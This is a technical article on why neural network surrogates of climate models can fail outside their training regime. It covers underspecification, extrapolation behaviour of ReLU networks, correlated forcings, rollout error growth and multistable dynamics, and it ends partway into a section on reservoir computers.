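# Why neural surrogate models fail outside their training regime, and what this means for climate projections

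## Learned stand-ins for climate models, and what a projection asks of them

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to stand in for all or part of a computationally intensive physics-based simulation. In climate science, the simulation is usually a global climate model, which needs a supercomputer. A surrogate trained on its output can produce similar maps of temperature, wind and rain in a small fraction of the time. Some surrogates now run stably for a thousand simulated years and closely reproduce the climate of recent decades. To be useful for climate projections, they must also respond correctly to climates warmer than any in their training data, which these results do not establish.

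Most of the literature calls these networks emulators, but "surrogate" is less ambiguous. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also uses "emulator" for simple climate models built from simplified physical formulas (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026, *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*).

### State, update rule and forcing

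A dynamical system has a state, which is a list of numbers describing it at one moment, and an update rule that turns the present state into the state a little later. For the atmosphere, the state holds the temperature, humidity, pressure and wind at every point of a grid. Many systems also have a forcing, an influence imposed from outside, such as sunlight or the concentration of carbon dioxide. In symbols:

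x(t + Δt) = F(x(t), b(t))

Here x is the state, b the forcing, F the update rule and Δt the time step.

The atmosphere is chaotic. Two simulations that start from almost identical states stay close for some days, then diverge until their weather is no more alike than that of two random days in the same season. This makes detailed weather forecasts impossible beyond a few weeks. Changes in weather statistics may still be predictable when the conditions imposed on the system change, according to the glossary in the IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021). For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Lyon on 14 July 2080, but scientists can estimate how much warmer an average July will be by then if emissions follow a given path.

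The climate of a place is the statistical description of its weather, by convention over 30 years. The IPCC distinguishes climate predictions from climate projections. A prediction starts from the actual present state and estimates what will happen over the coming seasons or years. A projection is the simulated response to a scenario of emissions, concentrations and land use, which may or may not come about. Weather forecasting depends mainly on the starting state, x(0), while projection depends on b. Watson-Parris (2020), in *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart*, found that the spread of the current generation of temperature projections reflects this. Chaotic variability is the main source of uncertainty for about ten years, followed by differences between models and, after 50 years or more, the choice of scenario.

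Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) stress a further difficulty for surrogates in their review, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*. In forecasting, b hardly differs from the previous year's, but a projection needs the response of F to values of b for which no observations exist. Some of these cases, such as a twentieth century without greenhouse emissions, are hypothetical and can never be observed.

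### What a physics-based model computes

A climate model solves the equations for fluid motion and for the conservation of mass, energy and water on a three-dimensional grid covering the planet. *Physical climate models*, an introduction by the Quebec climate research consortium Ouranos, gives a typical time step of 5 to 20 minutes, more than a hundred output variables, and several million lines of code. The user supplies the shape of the continents and sea floor, the composition of the air and the incoming sunlight. The dynamical core is the part of the program that solves the equations for large-scale air flow.

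LMD's *How does a climate model work?* describes models with grid boxes about 100 km wide, far larger than a thundercloud. These models therefore approximate clouds, rain, turbulence and radiation with formulas called parameterizations. One formula estimates how much of the vapour in a box condenses, how much of the condensed water falls as rain, and how much of the rain evaporates on the way down. Modellers tune the uncertain constants in these formulas against observations. Watson-Parris notes that many combinations of constants give a plausible present climate. Cloud parameterizations in particular strongly influence how much a model warms.

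Smaller boxes would remove some of the guesswork but require more computation. Halving their width quadruples their number in every layer and usually requires halving the time step, so the computation increases about eightfold. For a kilometre-scale model, CMIP (2026), the international project that coordinates climate-model experiments, reports about 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year, where a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. Projections need many simulated decades, repeated for several scenarios and several starting states.

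### Four kinds of surrogate

A *global surrogate* produces the state of the whole atmosphere or ocean. ACE2, built at the Allen Institute for AI (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, *ACE2*, 2024), has the longest record of tests. Its inputs are air temperature, humidity and wind in eight layers, several surface values, and a set of forcings: sea surface temperature (SST), sea ice, sunlight and the global mean concentration of carbon dioxide. It predicts the atmosphere's state six hours later, along with rainfall and energy fluxes. On one graphics processor it simulates about 1,500 years per day, using 11 watt-hours per simulated year, compared with 8,250 for the physics-based model SHiELD at the same resolution. SamudrACE couples ACE2 to a learned ocean model, so it does not need SST from an outside source. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) reports that SamudrACE was trained on a simulation of the pre-industrial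 climate with constant forcing, which contains no response to changing forcing.

A *learned scheme* replaces a single parameterization inside a physics-based host model. A convection scheme, for example, represents the rising of warm, moist air that makes thunderclouds. It typically takes in the temperature and humidity of one column of grid boxes and outputs the rates at which convection heats and dries each box. Its training data usually come from simulations fine enough to resolve the clouds, averaged onto the host model's coarse grid. The host model calls the scheme at every time step and handles the rest of the physics. Watson-Parris expected such schemes to save only a modest amount of computing time, and saw their value in better parameterizations.

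A *hybrid model* runs learned parts together with a physics-based solver. Its inputs and outputs are much the same as a global surrogate's, but the dynamical core still computes the large-scale winds. In Google's NeuralGCM, the core is differentiable, so the training procedure can trace an error in the final forecast back through it to the learned parts. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) reports that NeuralGCM's training simulations last from six hours to five days. According to Beucler and colleagues, the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) instead adjusts the learned parts until the model's long-run statistics, such as cloud cover, match the observed ones.

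A *scenario emulator* predicts climate averages, such as a map of mean temperature for each year, from a path of emissions or concentrations, without simulating the weather. It is trained on the results of physics-based simulations under several scenarios. The approach developed from pattern scaling, which multiplies a fixed map of change by the global mean warming. Training examples are scarce even though the archives are large. Watson-Parris cites a set of simulations that fills more than 500 terabytes but has only 40 independent members.

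### Where the training data come from

Many global surrogates learn from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European weather centre ECMWF, which goes back to 1940. The forecast model fills in where observations are sparse, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues warn that ERA5's rainfall and energy fluxes differ noticeably from satellite and station measurements. A reanalysis also contains only one history, in which carbon dioxide, ocean temperature and the other influences changed together.

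The alternative is to train the surrogate on the output of a physics-based model, called its parent model. Developers can run the parent under any forcing, but the surrogate also copies the parent's errors, as Schmidt and colleagues note. The ACE family of surrogates shows how much the choice of training data matters. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) compares three of its members. One learned from a US weather model driven by a repeating average year of sea surface temperatures, with greenhouse gases fixed. Another learned from the atmosphere of a US Department of Energy climate model, and the third from ERA5. Only the ERA5 version takes carbon dioxide as an input.

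Much of the testing uses prescribed sea surface temperature (SST) runs. In these runs, the modeller simulates only the atmosphere and supplies the ocean temperature as a forcing, often from monthly observations. This keeps the simulated climate near the real one and makes different models easy to compare, which is why the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) adopted the design. But the ocean cannot respond to the atmosphere in these runs.

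### One training step and one rollout

Take ACE2 and an arbitrary date, 1 March 1985. The training program reads the atmosphere's state at midnight, x₀, and the forcing, b₀. The network N, with its 450 million adjustable parameters θ, computes an estimate for 06:00. The program feeds that estimate back in with the forcing for 06:00 and obtains an estimate for noon:

x̂₁ = N(x₀, b₀; θ)

x̂₂ = N(x̂₁, b₁; θ)

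It then compares both estimates with what the archive holds for those hours. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the mean squared error over about 50 output variables, scaled and weighted, and summed over the two steps:

L(θ) = mean (x̂₁ − x₁)² + mean (x̂₂ − x₂)²

The program uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce L. It makes those small changes to all the parameters, then repeats this with another date. Training took about four and a half days on eight graphics processors.

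A rollout uses the finished network without the archive's states. The modeller supplies one starting state, and from then on the network's own output is its next input, while the forcing continues to come from outside:

x̂ₙ = N(x̂ₙ₋₁, bₙ₋₁; θ)

Watt-Meyer and colleagues started ACE2 in January 1940 and let it run through December 2020, about 118,000 steps. They compared averages, trends and variability, since nobody expects the storms of a given week to match the real ones. ACE2's global mean temperature followed ERA5 closely. Its climate also did not drift in a 1,000-year run under the repeated conditions of an average year.

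The network is trained on twelve-hour forecasts but used for eighty-year runs. An error of a thousandth of a degree per step, always in the same direction, would barely change the loss. Over one year of 1,461 steps, it would add up to about one and a half degrees if nothing opposed it. A low loss therefore does not guarantee a good climate, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues chose among saved versions of the network by comparing their errors in five-year rollouts.

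### Inside and outside the training data

Conditions are *in-distribution* if they lie within the range and combinations that the training data cover. For ACE2 trained on ERA5, the SST and carbon dioxide of 1985 are in-distribution. Data are *out-of-sample* if they were not used in training, even if they resemble the training data. ACE2's developers withheld 2001 to 2010 and trained on years before and after, so that decade is out-of-sample but still mostly in-distribution. Conditions are *out-of-distribution* if they lie outside the range or combinations that the training data cover. An ocean 4 kelvin warmer everywhere is one example. Another is the ocean temperatures of 2020 combined with the carbon dioxide of 1940, which both occur in the record but never together. Usage varies, and *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) calls its runs with a uniformly warmer ocean "out-of-sample",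 which is correct, though they are also out-of-distribution.

The real atmosphere is already moving away from its recent past. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, split the ERA5 record from 1979 to 2025 into five periods and compared each later one with 1979–1988, using monthly values of temperature, precipitation, water vapour and the height of a mid-level pressure surface. Their main measure was the energy distance:

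ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are independent draws from one period, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other, and E denotes an average. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The evidence for a difference was stronger for periods further from the baseline. The test shows that the shift is detectable in globally averaged data, but the test alone does not show that the shift is large enough to degrade a network's predictions.

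Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency or range but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues argue that climate change is a covariate shift because air obeys the same conservation laws whether the climate is warm or cold. That holds if the network receives every input that matters, but ACE2 does not. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that the ERA5 version has no input for aerosols, which are fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, that on balance cool the planet.

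Suppose, in invented units, that greenhouse gases warm the surface by c and aerosols cool it by a, so that the true response is c − a. Suppose also that a was always half of c during the training years. A network that receives only c can fit the record perfectly with the rule "response = c/2". If clean-air laws then remove the aerosols while c stays high, the true response becomes c and the network gives half of it. No law of physics has changed, yet the relation between what the network receives and what happens next has. With y for the outcome:

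E[y | x, b] = Σₐ F(x, b, a) · P(a | x, b)

The physics, F, is fixed, but the probability P of each aerosol level a, given the visible inputs, depends on the period and on policy, so the left-hand side can also change. More data from the same period would not help, because the two influences always varied together in that period. AIMIP has a stronger version of the same problem by design. Henn and colleagues barred carbon dioxide as an input, since a network can infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when past El Niños occurred. Greenhouse warming then reaches the network only through its correlation with ocean temperature.

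### Why the score comes too late

A weather centre can check Monday's five-day forecast on Saturday, and it gets hundreds of such checks a year. A projection of average climate for 2071–2100 cannot be fully checked until 2101, long after the decisions that relied on it. Even then, the comparison is fair only if emissions followed the assumed scenario. In Tandon's *Experts* (2026), a set of interviews for the website Carbon Brief, Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office and William Collins of the University of East Anglia both say the central difficulty is that weather models can be trained and tested on plentiful observations, while none exist for the future climate.

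Physics-based models are in the same position, as Beucler and colleagues point out, and their estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide differ considerably. Today, developers can withhold some of a parent model's warm-climate simulations from training and test whether the surrogate reproduces them. Passing this test shows that the surrogate is faithful to its parent, but not whether the parent is right about the Earth.

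## Why a good fit in one climate does not fix behaviour in another

To test a network in a warmer climate, developers need warm-climate simulations that were withheld from training, because even plentiful data from one climate do not determine how the network will respond to another. The reasons are mathematical, and most of them apply to any trained model.

### Many functions fit the same data

Take a surrogate with a single input x, and training examples only for x between 0 and 1. If the true function is f, then the function

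g(x) = f(x) + k · max(0, x − 1)²

agrees with f at every training point, whatever the value of k. At x = 2 it is wrong by k, which can be any number. Withheld examples between 0 and 1 cannot expose the error, since f and g agree there too. Training returns one member of this family, and the loss has no influence on which one. The choice depends on the form of the network, the starting values of its parameters and the details of the training procedure. Researchers call the resulting preference for some functions over others an inductive bias.

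D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on withheld data similar to the training data. They retrained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only details that left this score the same, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. They then ran stress tests with altered or unusual inputs, and networks with the same score on the withheld data performed differently.

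D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where even the best fit to the training data is wrong for the intended use. ACE2's missing aerosol input is a structural problem, because no function of its inputs can be right both before and after clean-air laws. In the example with k, by contrast, the correct function fits the data perfectly, but so do infinitely many wrong ones.

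### What the domain-adaptation bound guarantees

A well-known guarantee for models moved to new conditions comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns binary classification, where a model h answers 0 or 1 and its error ε is the probability of a wrong answer. The source, S, is the set of conditions that supplied the training data, and the target, T, is the new set. Leaving out a term that shrinks as samples grow, the bound is:

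ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Any two models disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of the models under consideration. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one of these models achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

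If the source error is 2 percent, half the divergence 5 percent and the joint error 1 percent, the target error is at most 8 percent. This bound is useful in one of the paper's examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, because the new user's emails are available, even if nobody has marked which ones are spam, and people mostly agree on what spam is.

The bound gives little assurance about a future climate. Estimating d requires a sample of target inputs, and nobody has observed the states of a warmer atmosphere. A physics-based model can supply approximate states, but even then the bound can be too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it separates them, the larger the divergence. Global mean SST has varied by little more than a kelvin over the ERA5 period, so a threshold on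 it perfectly separates today's ocean from one 4 kelvin warmer. If the models under consideration are flexible enough to express that threshold, d takes its maximum value of 2. The bound then becomes ε_T ≤ ε_S + 1 + λ, which is true of any model because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The joint error, λ, is even harder to estimate because it depends on the correct answers in the target climate. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, but this assumption fails if an influence missing from the inputs changes between the two climates, as in the aerosol example.

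A surrogate may do well in an ocean 4 kelvin warmer even when the bound on its error there is uninformative. But its error in the training climate gives no reason to expect this, so any reason has to come from knowledge of the network or the physics.

### How networks continue past their data

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. With one input and one layer of such units, the network's output is a chain of straight segments, and each unit adds at most one kink. Training places the kinks where the data curve, and beyond the last kink the output continues as a straight line.

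This shows only that a ReLU network becomes linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly it happens. Their theorem covers networks with two layers, trained with a squared loss in an idealised setting where the layers are infinitely wide and the training steps infinitely small. Let v be any direction from the origin, t the distance along it and h a further step. Then

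[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t grows,

where β_v is a constant slope for that direction, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training range, a straight line already accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in their output. The networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and succeeded with linear ones if the training data covered enough directions. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extends the linear result to fully connected networks with any number of layers, in the same idealised setting. It also shows that networks whose layers multiply signals together can continue as curves of higher degree.

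Networks with different units extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. All three fitted that range almost exactly. Beyond it, the ReLU network roughly followed the tangent, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36. The network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in current large networks. It followed the parabola best as far as x = 6, but much farther out it also grew only linearly, returning about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

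Large networks with many inputs may behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best single answer for the whole training set. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants in the network that do not vary with the input. There were exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network, and none of the tests involved a simulator. Still, a global surrogate has many thousands of inputs, so its predictions could as plausibly drift back towards the average training climate as continue in a straight line.

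Humidity shows how much the difference matters. Near the surface of a warm tropical ocean, a kilogram of air can hold about 20 grams of water vapour before condensation begins. This limit, the saturation humidity, grows by about 6.5 percent per kelvin. With continuous growth, and ΔT for the warming beyond the warmest training data:

q(ΔT) = 20 · exp(0.065 · ΔT)

At 4 kelvin of warming, the true value is 25.9 g/kg. A straight line that continues from the edge of the data with the correct slope, 1.3 g/kg per kelvin, gives 25.2, and a network that saturates at that edge gives 20. All three can fit the present climate equally well, yet the straight line misses about an eighth of the increase and the network misses all of it. At 8 kelvin, the true value is 33.6, the straight line gives 30.4 and the network still gives 20. The straight line's error is more than four times as large at 8 kelvin as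 at 4.

Assuming that a ReLU network extrapolates with the correct slope is already generous. If its last segment is a chord covering the top 2 kelvin of the training range, the slope is 1.22 and the prediction reaches only 24.9 at 4 kelvin.

The error also depends on how the developer poses the problem. The logarithm of q is exactly linear in temperature:

ln q = ln 20 + 0.065 · ΔT

A network that predicts ln q can therefore continue along a straight line and still reach 25.9. Xu and colleagues propose that successful extrapolation generally works this way, with the nonlinear part of the task built into the inputs or the architecture so that the network has only a linear part to learn. Their tests on shortest paths through graphs and on bodies moving under mutual forces supported this explanation. The method depends on knowing the right transformation. Physics supplies it for saturation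 humidity, but no such formula is known for the response of clouds to warming.

### Inputs that always change together

A surrogate can fail even when every relation is linear. Suppose that land warms by 1.2 kelvin for each kelvin of ocean warming, plus 0.3 kelvin for each doubling of carbon dioxide with the ocean temperature held fixed. The numbers are illustrative. With s for the rise in SST and c for the number of doublings, the true land warming is:

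y = 1.2 s + 0.3 c

Suppose also that in the training data half a doubling accompanies each kelvin of ocean warming, so that s = 2c throughout. Substituting gives

y = 1.2 · 2c + 0.3 c = 2.7 c

A model that predicts land warming from carbon dioxide alone, at 2.7 kelvin per doubling, fits the data perfectly. So does a model that predicts it from SST alone, at 1.35 kelvin per kelvin of SST warming. Any rule y = αs + βc fits perfectly if 2α + β = 2.7, so the data determine only this combination of α and β, not their individual values.

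Gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters described earlier, does settle on one rule. Developers usually rescale inputs so that all have the same spread. Here, rescaling makes the two inputs identical. A linear model that starts from zero then adjusts both equally, and ends with 0.675 s + 1.35 c. The rules differ as soon as the inputs separate:

| Land warming in kelvin | True | CO2 only | SST only | Equal split |
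|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST +4 K, two doublings | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| SST +4 K, CO2 fixed | 4.8 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| SST fixed, one doubling | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.35 |

In the first row, SST and carbon dioxide keep their training ratio, so every rule is right, even if no training example was so warm. In the second row, the rule based on carbon dioxide alone predicts no warming, but the true warming is 4.8 kelvin. The equal split also depends on the rescaling, which is an arbitrary choice. Without it, the same procedure gives 1.08 s + 0.54 c and predicts 4.3 kelvin for the second row instead of 2.7.

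Xu and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. Their theorem on successful extrapolation applies to linear targets and requires training data in every direction from the origin. Data with s = 2c lie on a single line, so they don't meet this requirement. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of animal and background are missing. In their experiments, holding one input constant or restricting some inputs to one sign made the errors much larger, even though the target was linear.

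Real inputs are never perfectly correlated. El Niño warms the tropical Pacific in some years and not in others, while carbon dioxide rises steadily, and this difference helps a surrogate separate the effect of SST from that of carbon dioxide. The estimates can still be imprecise. In a linear regression on two inputs with correlation r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times as large as with uncorrelated inputs, or about 50 times as large at r = 0.99. El Niño also warms the ocean in a particular pattern, so a coefficient learned from it may not hold for an ocean that warms everywhere. Some real surrogates do mix up the effects of SST and carbon dioxide, as a later section describes.

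### How small errors add up in a rollout

So far each example has involved a single prediction. In a rollout, each output also carries the errors of earlier steps. Let eₙ be the error in some slowly varying average, such as global mean air temperature, after n steps. Let δ be the new error that the network adds at each step, and let ρ be the fraction of an existing error that survives one step. Then

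eₙ₊₁ = ρ eₙ + δ

Starting from e₀ = 0, the first few errors are δ, δ(1 + ρ) and δ(1 + ρ + ρ²). The sum of this series is

eₙ = δ (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

for any ρ other than 1. If ρ = 1, nothing removes old errors, and eₙ = nδ.

Without damping, the error of δ = 0.001 kelvin per six-hour step in the earlier example adds up to about 15 kelvin after ten years. If errors instead fade over ten days, or 40 steps, then ρ = 0.975 and the total error levels off at δ/(1 − ρ) = 0.04 kelvin. If they take 100 days to fade, the limit is 0.4 kelvin. If the network slightly amplifies errors, with ρ = 1.001, the total error passes 3 kelvin within a year and reaches physically impossible values within ten years.

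ACE2's thousand-year run without drift shows that its errors are small or well damped under the conditions of that run. Either δ or ρ could change in another climate. A bias that averages out over today's seasons can have a constant sign in warmer air, where the training data do not constrain it. The run also used prescribed SST, which keeps pulling the air temperature back, and a coupled surrogate lacks this restraint.

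Damping also determines how strongly the system responds to a forcing, so a network can be nearly perfect at each step and still give the wrong amount of warming. Suppose a forcing adds φ = 0.01 kelvin per step. The temperature then rises until damping balances the forcing, at

Δx = φ / (1 − ρ)

If the true ρ is 0.9975 and the surrogate's is 0.998, the surrogate projects a final warming of 5 kelvin instead of the correct 4. When the temperature is 1 kelvin away from its average, this difference in ρ changes the next six-hour prediction by only 0.0005 kelvin. Other errors would hide such a small difference in the training loss, yet it makes the projected warming a quarter too large.

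The same arithmetic applies to the whole planet. Its feedback parameter is the extra energy it loses to space for each kelvin of warming, and the final warming is roughly the forcing divided by this parameter. A feedback parameter that is 20 percent too small therefore makes the warming 25 percent too large.

### Regimes that the data never visit

The error formula assumes that the surrogate and the true system approach the same long-term behaviour, but some systems have several possible long-term behaviours. An attractor is a set of states into which a system settles, such as a point of rest, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead there. A system with two or more attractors is multistable. When a rollout passes close to the border between two basins, a very small error can put it in the wrong one.

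Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, ask what a model can learn about one basin from data that come only from another. They define two measures of error that do not compare trajectories point by point, because chaos would make even a perfect model fail such a comparison.

The *statistical error* compares how much time the true system and the model spend in each part of the state space. For every starting point x, this gives two distributions, μ and μ̂. The distance between them is the sliced Wasserstein distance, SW₁. It measures how far one would have to shift the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections. The error adds this up over a region U of starting points:

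E_stat = ∫ SW₁(μₓ, μ̂ₓ) dx, with x ranging over U

The *topological error* is the fraction of starting points from which the model ends in the wrong kind of long-term behaviour. The behaviour counts as right if the model's final states lie close to the true ones and its Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate or converge, meet two conditions. All must have the correct sign, and the largest must be close to its true value, within 25 percent in the experiments.

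Göring and colleagues then prove that if a model misses an attractor Aₖ, both errors are proportional to the volume of its basin B(Aₖ):

E ∝ vol(B(Aₖ))

The model ends up in the wrong place from every starting point in the missed basin, so each of these points adds to the topological error. If the missed basin fills 30 percent of the tested region and the model is right everywhere else, the error is about 0.3. For the same model, a test that starts only in the known basin gives an error of zero.

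They call a problem *strictly learnable* if every model with zero error in the training basins also has zero error in the others. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller assumes in advance.

SINDy uses regression to find the weights of candidate terms, such as x, x² and xy, that the modeller lists in advance. Göring and colleagues prove that, if the true equations are known to be weighted sums of the listed terms, a single trajectory from one basin can determine them everywhere, provided the trajectory does not itself satisfy an equation made of those terms. Motion around the unit circle breaks this condition because x² + y² − 1 is zero all along it, so adding any multiple of that expression to the equations would not change the fit.

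Now suppose the modeller assumes only that the rates of change vary smoothly from state to state. The problem is then not strictly learnable, and the proof constructs the counterexamples. Let f be the true rule for the rates of change, and choose a small region inside the unseen basin. Let Λ be a smooth function that equals 1 in the core of that region and 0 outside it, and let s be a rule that draws nearby states to a false point of rest. The altered rule is

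g = f + Λ · (s − f)

The rule equals f wherever Λ = 0, which includes the whole training basin, and equals s in the core of the chosen region. Moving the false point of rest gives infinitely many such rules. All have zero error in training and an error above some fixed amount in the unseen basin. No loss function can distinguish them, even with unlimited noise-free data from the training basin. The proof requires a multistable system and does not cover flows that eventually carry some states from any part of the unseen region into any other part.

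The theorem establishes that bad solutions exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Göring and colleagues tested this on the Duffing system, a damped oscillator that comes to rest at one of two points, like a ball in a double valley. They trained three kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin: a reservoir computer (a fixed random network in which only the output layer is trained), a neural ODE (a network that supplies rates of change to a standard equation solver), and a recurrent network built from ReLUs. All three matched the training basin but failed to reproduce the other. More data from the same basin did not improve the recurrent network, but data from both basins quickly did. A system with two chaotic attractors gave the same result. SINDy recovered both basins of the Duffing system when its list included the cubic term, and failed without it.

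A further experiment shows that the three networks' limited size was not the cause. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and continued training them on data from one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the basin they were retrained on hardly changed, so training had moved the networks away from a correct solution. An analysis of the loss suggests that this happened because data from one basin constrain the parameters less. In networks with about 500 parameters, the loss was flat along about 180 independent directions in parameter space with data from both basins, and along about 310 with data from one. The parameters could drift along these extra directions without increasing the loss. The ReLU networks also tended to start training with a single attractor, which favours solutions that have only one. Retraining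 had the same effect on models of a six-variable version of Lorenz-96, a simple model of the atmosphere.

A model without built-in structure can sometimes predict behaviour outside its training regime. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained reservoir computers on one basin of the same Duffing system. The trained models found the unseen point of rest when the training trajectories started from a wide enough range of states. This is consistent with the theorem, since a training method may happen to yield the correct solution among all those that fit the data.

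The negative theorem also does not cover models with suitable structural priors (built-in structure), such as SINDy with the right list or a network with the right symmetry. The Duffing equations, for example, stay the same if position and velocity both change sign, and this reflection maps each basin onto the other. A network forced to obey this symmetry would therefore get the second basin from data on the first. Hybrid climate models have a structural prior in their dynamical core, whose equations hold in any climate. The theorem still does not guarantee that these models will work in another climate, because their learned parts may be free to vary.

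### From separate basins to gradual warming

Göring and colleagues name climate science among the fields with multistable systems, but climate projections mostly concern a different kind of change. Rising carbon dioxide shifts the attractor itself, usually without making the climate jump into a separate existing basin.

Part of the theory applies almost unchanged to forcing if we treat the forcing b as an extra component of the state. The training data then cover only some values of b, and we can change the update rule for all values above those without affecting the fit, just as Göring and colleagues change it inside an unseen basin. Perfect knowledge of the present climate therefore does not determine the response to a forcing outside the record, unless the model has built-in structure that connects the two.

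The theorem about basin volume does not carry over in the same way. A slightly warmer climate has much in common with the present one, and a column of air over a warmed temperate ocean may resemble a subtropical column of today. If the true response is smooth, the error of a good continuation also starts small. For a straight line with the correct slope, it is at most

½ κ (ΔT)²

where κ is the largest curvature of the true response over the interval. For saturation humidity and 4 kelvin of warming, this limit is 0.9 g/kg, and the actual error was 0.7. Nothing similar limits the error in a missed basin, where a state just across the border can have an entirely different future. The experiments on separate basins are therefore a harsher test than modest, gradual warming. The smoothness argument has its own weak point, however, since it takes the slope for granted, and correlated inputs can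 make the slope wrong from the start.

Both problems arise at a tipping point, where a gradual change in forcing removes an attractor or creates a new one. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must predict behaviour beyond such a point from data on one side of it. In most textbook systems, a control parameter affects only a few terms of the equations. If a network lets the parameter influence all of its weights, the data leave many coefficients undetermined. Their effect can grow in proportion to the distance from the training range, until the model produces false tipping points. Trede and colleagues limited the parameter's influence to a few pathways, and trained the model to learn separately how the parameter moves the equilibrium points and how it changes the motion around them. Their models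 could then predict regimes beyond a tipping point without any data from those regimes. These were small systems with simple equations, but carbon dioxide has a similarly narrow role in a physics-based climate model, where it acts mainly through the calculation of radiation.

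## Experiments on small chaotic systems

A system of a few equations takes little computation to simulate at any forcing, so researchers can withhold a whole regime from training and still know what happens there. In these experiments, the forcing is usually one constant in the equations, called the control parameter. Researchers train a network at some values of this parameter, set it to a new value, and compare the network's rollout with the true solution.

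### One system with several regimes

The logistic map is a one-line model of a population x, expressed as a fraction of its maximum. Its control parameter is the growth rate r:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

For r between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/r. Near that value, each step multiplies any small deviation by 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the factor is −0.8, so the deviation switches sign at every step and dies away. At r = 3.2 the factor is −1.2, so the deviation grows until the population alternates between 0.51 and 0.80. The change at r = 3 is a bifurcation, a change in the kind of long-term behaviour as a control parameter passes a particular value. The cycle doubles to four values at r = 3.449, to eight at 3.544 and to sixteen at 3.564. The gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669, the Feigenbaum constant, and chaos begins near r = 3.57.

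A more drastic change comes at r = 4. Up to that point x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, because the largest possible output is r/4. At r = 4.01 the largest output is 1.0025. The next step takes x from there to about −0.01, and it then falls towards minus infinity. A trajectory escapes only if it lands within 0.025 of ½, which takes about 30 steps on average. Until then it looks like the ordinary chaos found just below r = 4. Mathematicians call this disappearance of a chaotic attractor a boundary crisis, which is one kind of tipping point. A network trained at r = 3.90, 3.95 and 3.99 would have no examples of escape in its training data.

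### Reservoir computers and the first results

Early successes at predicting such collapses came from reservoir computers. A reservoir is a network of several hundred units with fixed random connections. Its internal state h is a list of numbers, updated at every time step from its own previous value, the observed state x and the control parameter p:

h(t + Δt) = (1 − α) h(t) + α tanh[W h(t) + W_in x(t) + W_p (p + p₀)]

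x̂(t) = W_out h(t)

The function tanh keeps each signal between −1 and 1, α sets how quickly the reservoir responds, and p₀ is a constant offset. Training changes only W_out, while W, W_in and W_p stay as they were drawn. The experimenter drives the reservoir with a true trajectory, records h, and uses linear regression with a penalty on large weights to find the W_out that best reproduces the trajectory. This takes about a second. For prediction, the output x̂ replaces x as the input, and the reservoir runs by itself. The parameter p adds a constant to the input of every unit, so a new value of p changes how the reservoir behaves.

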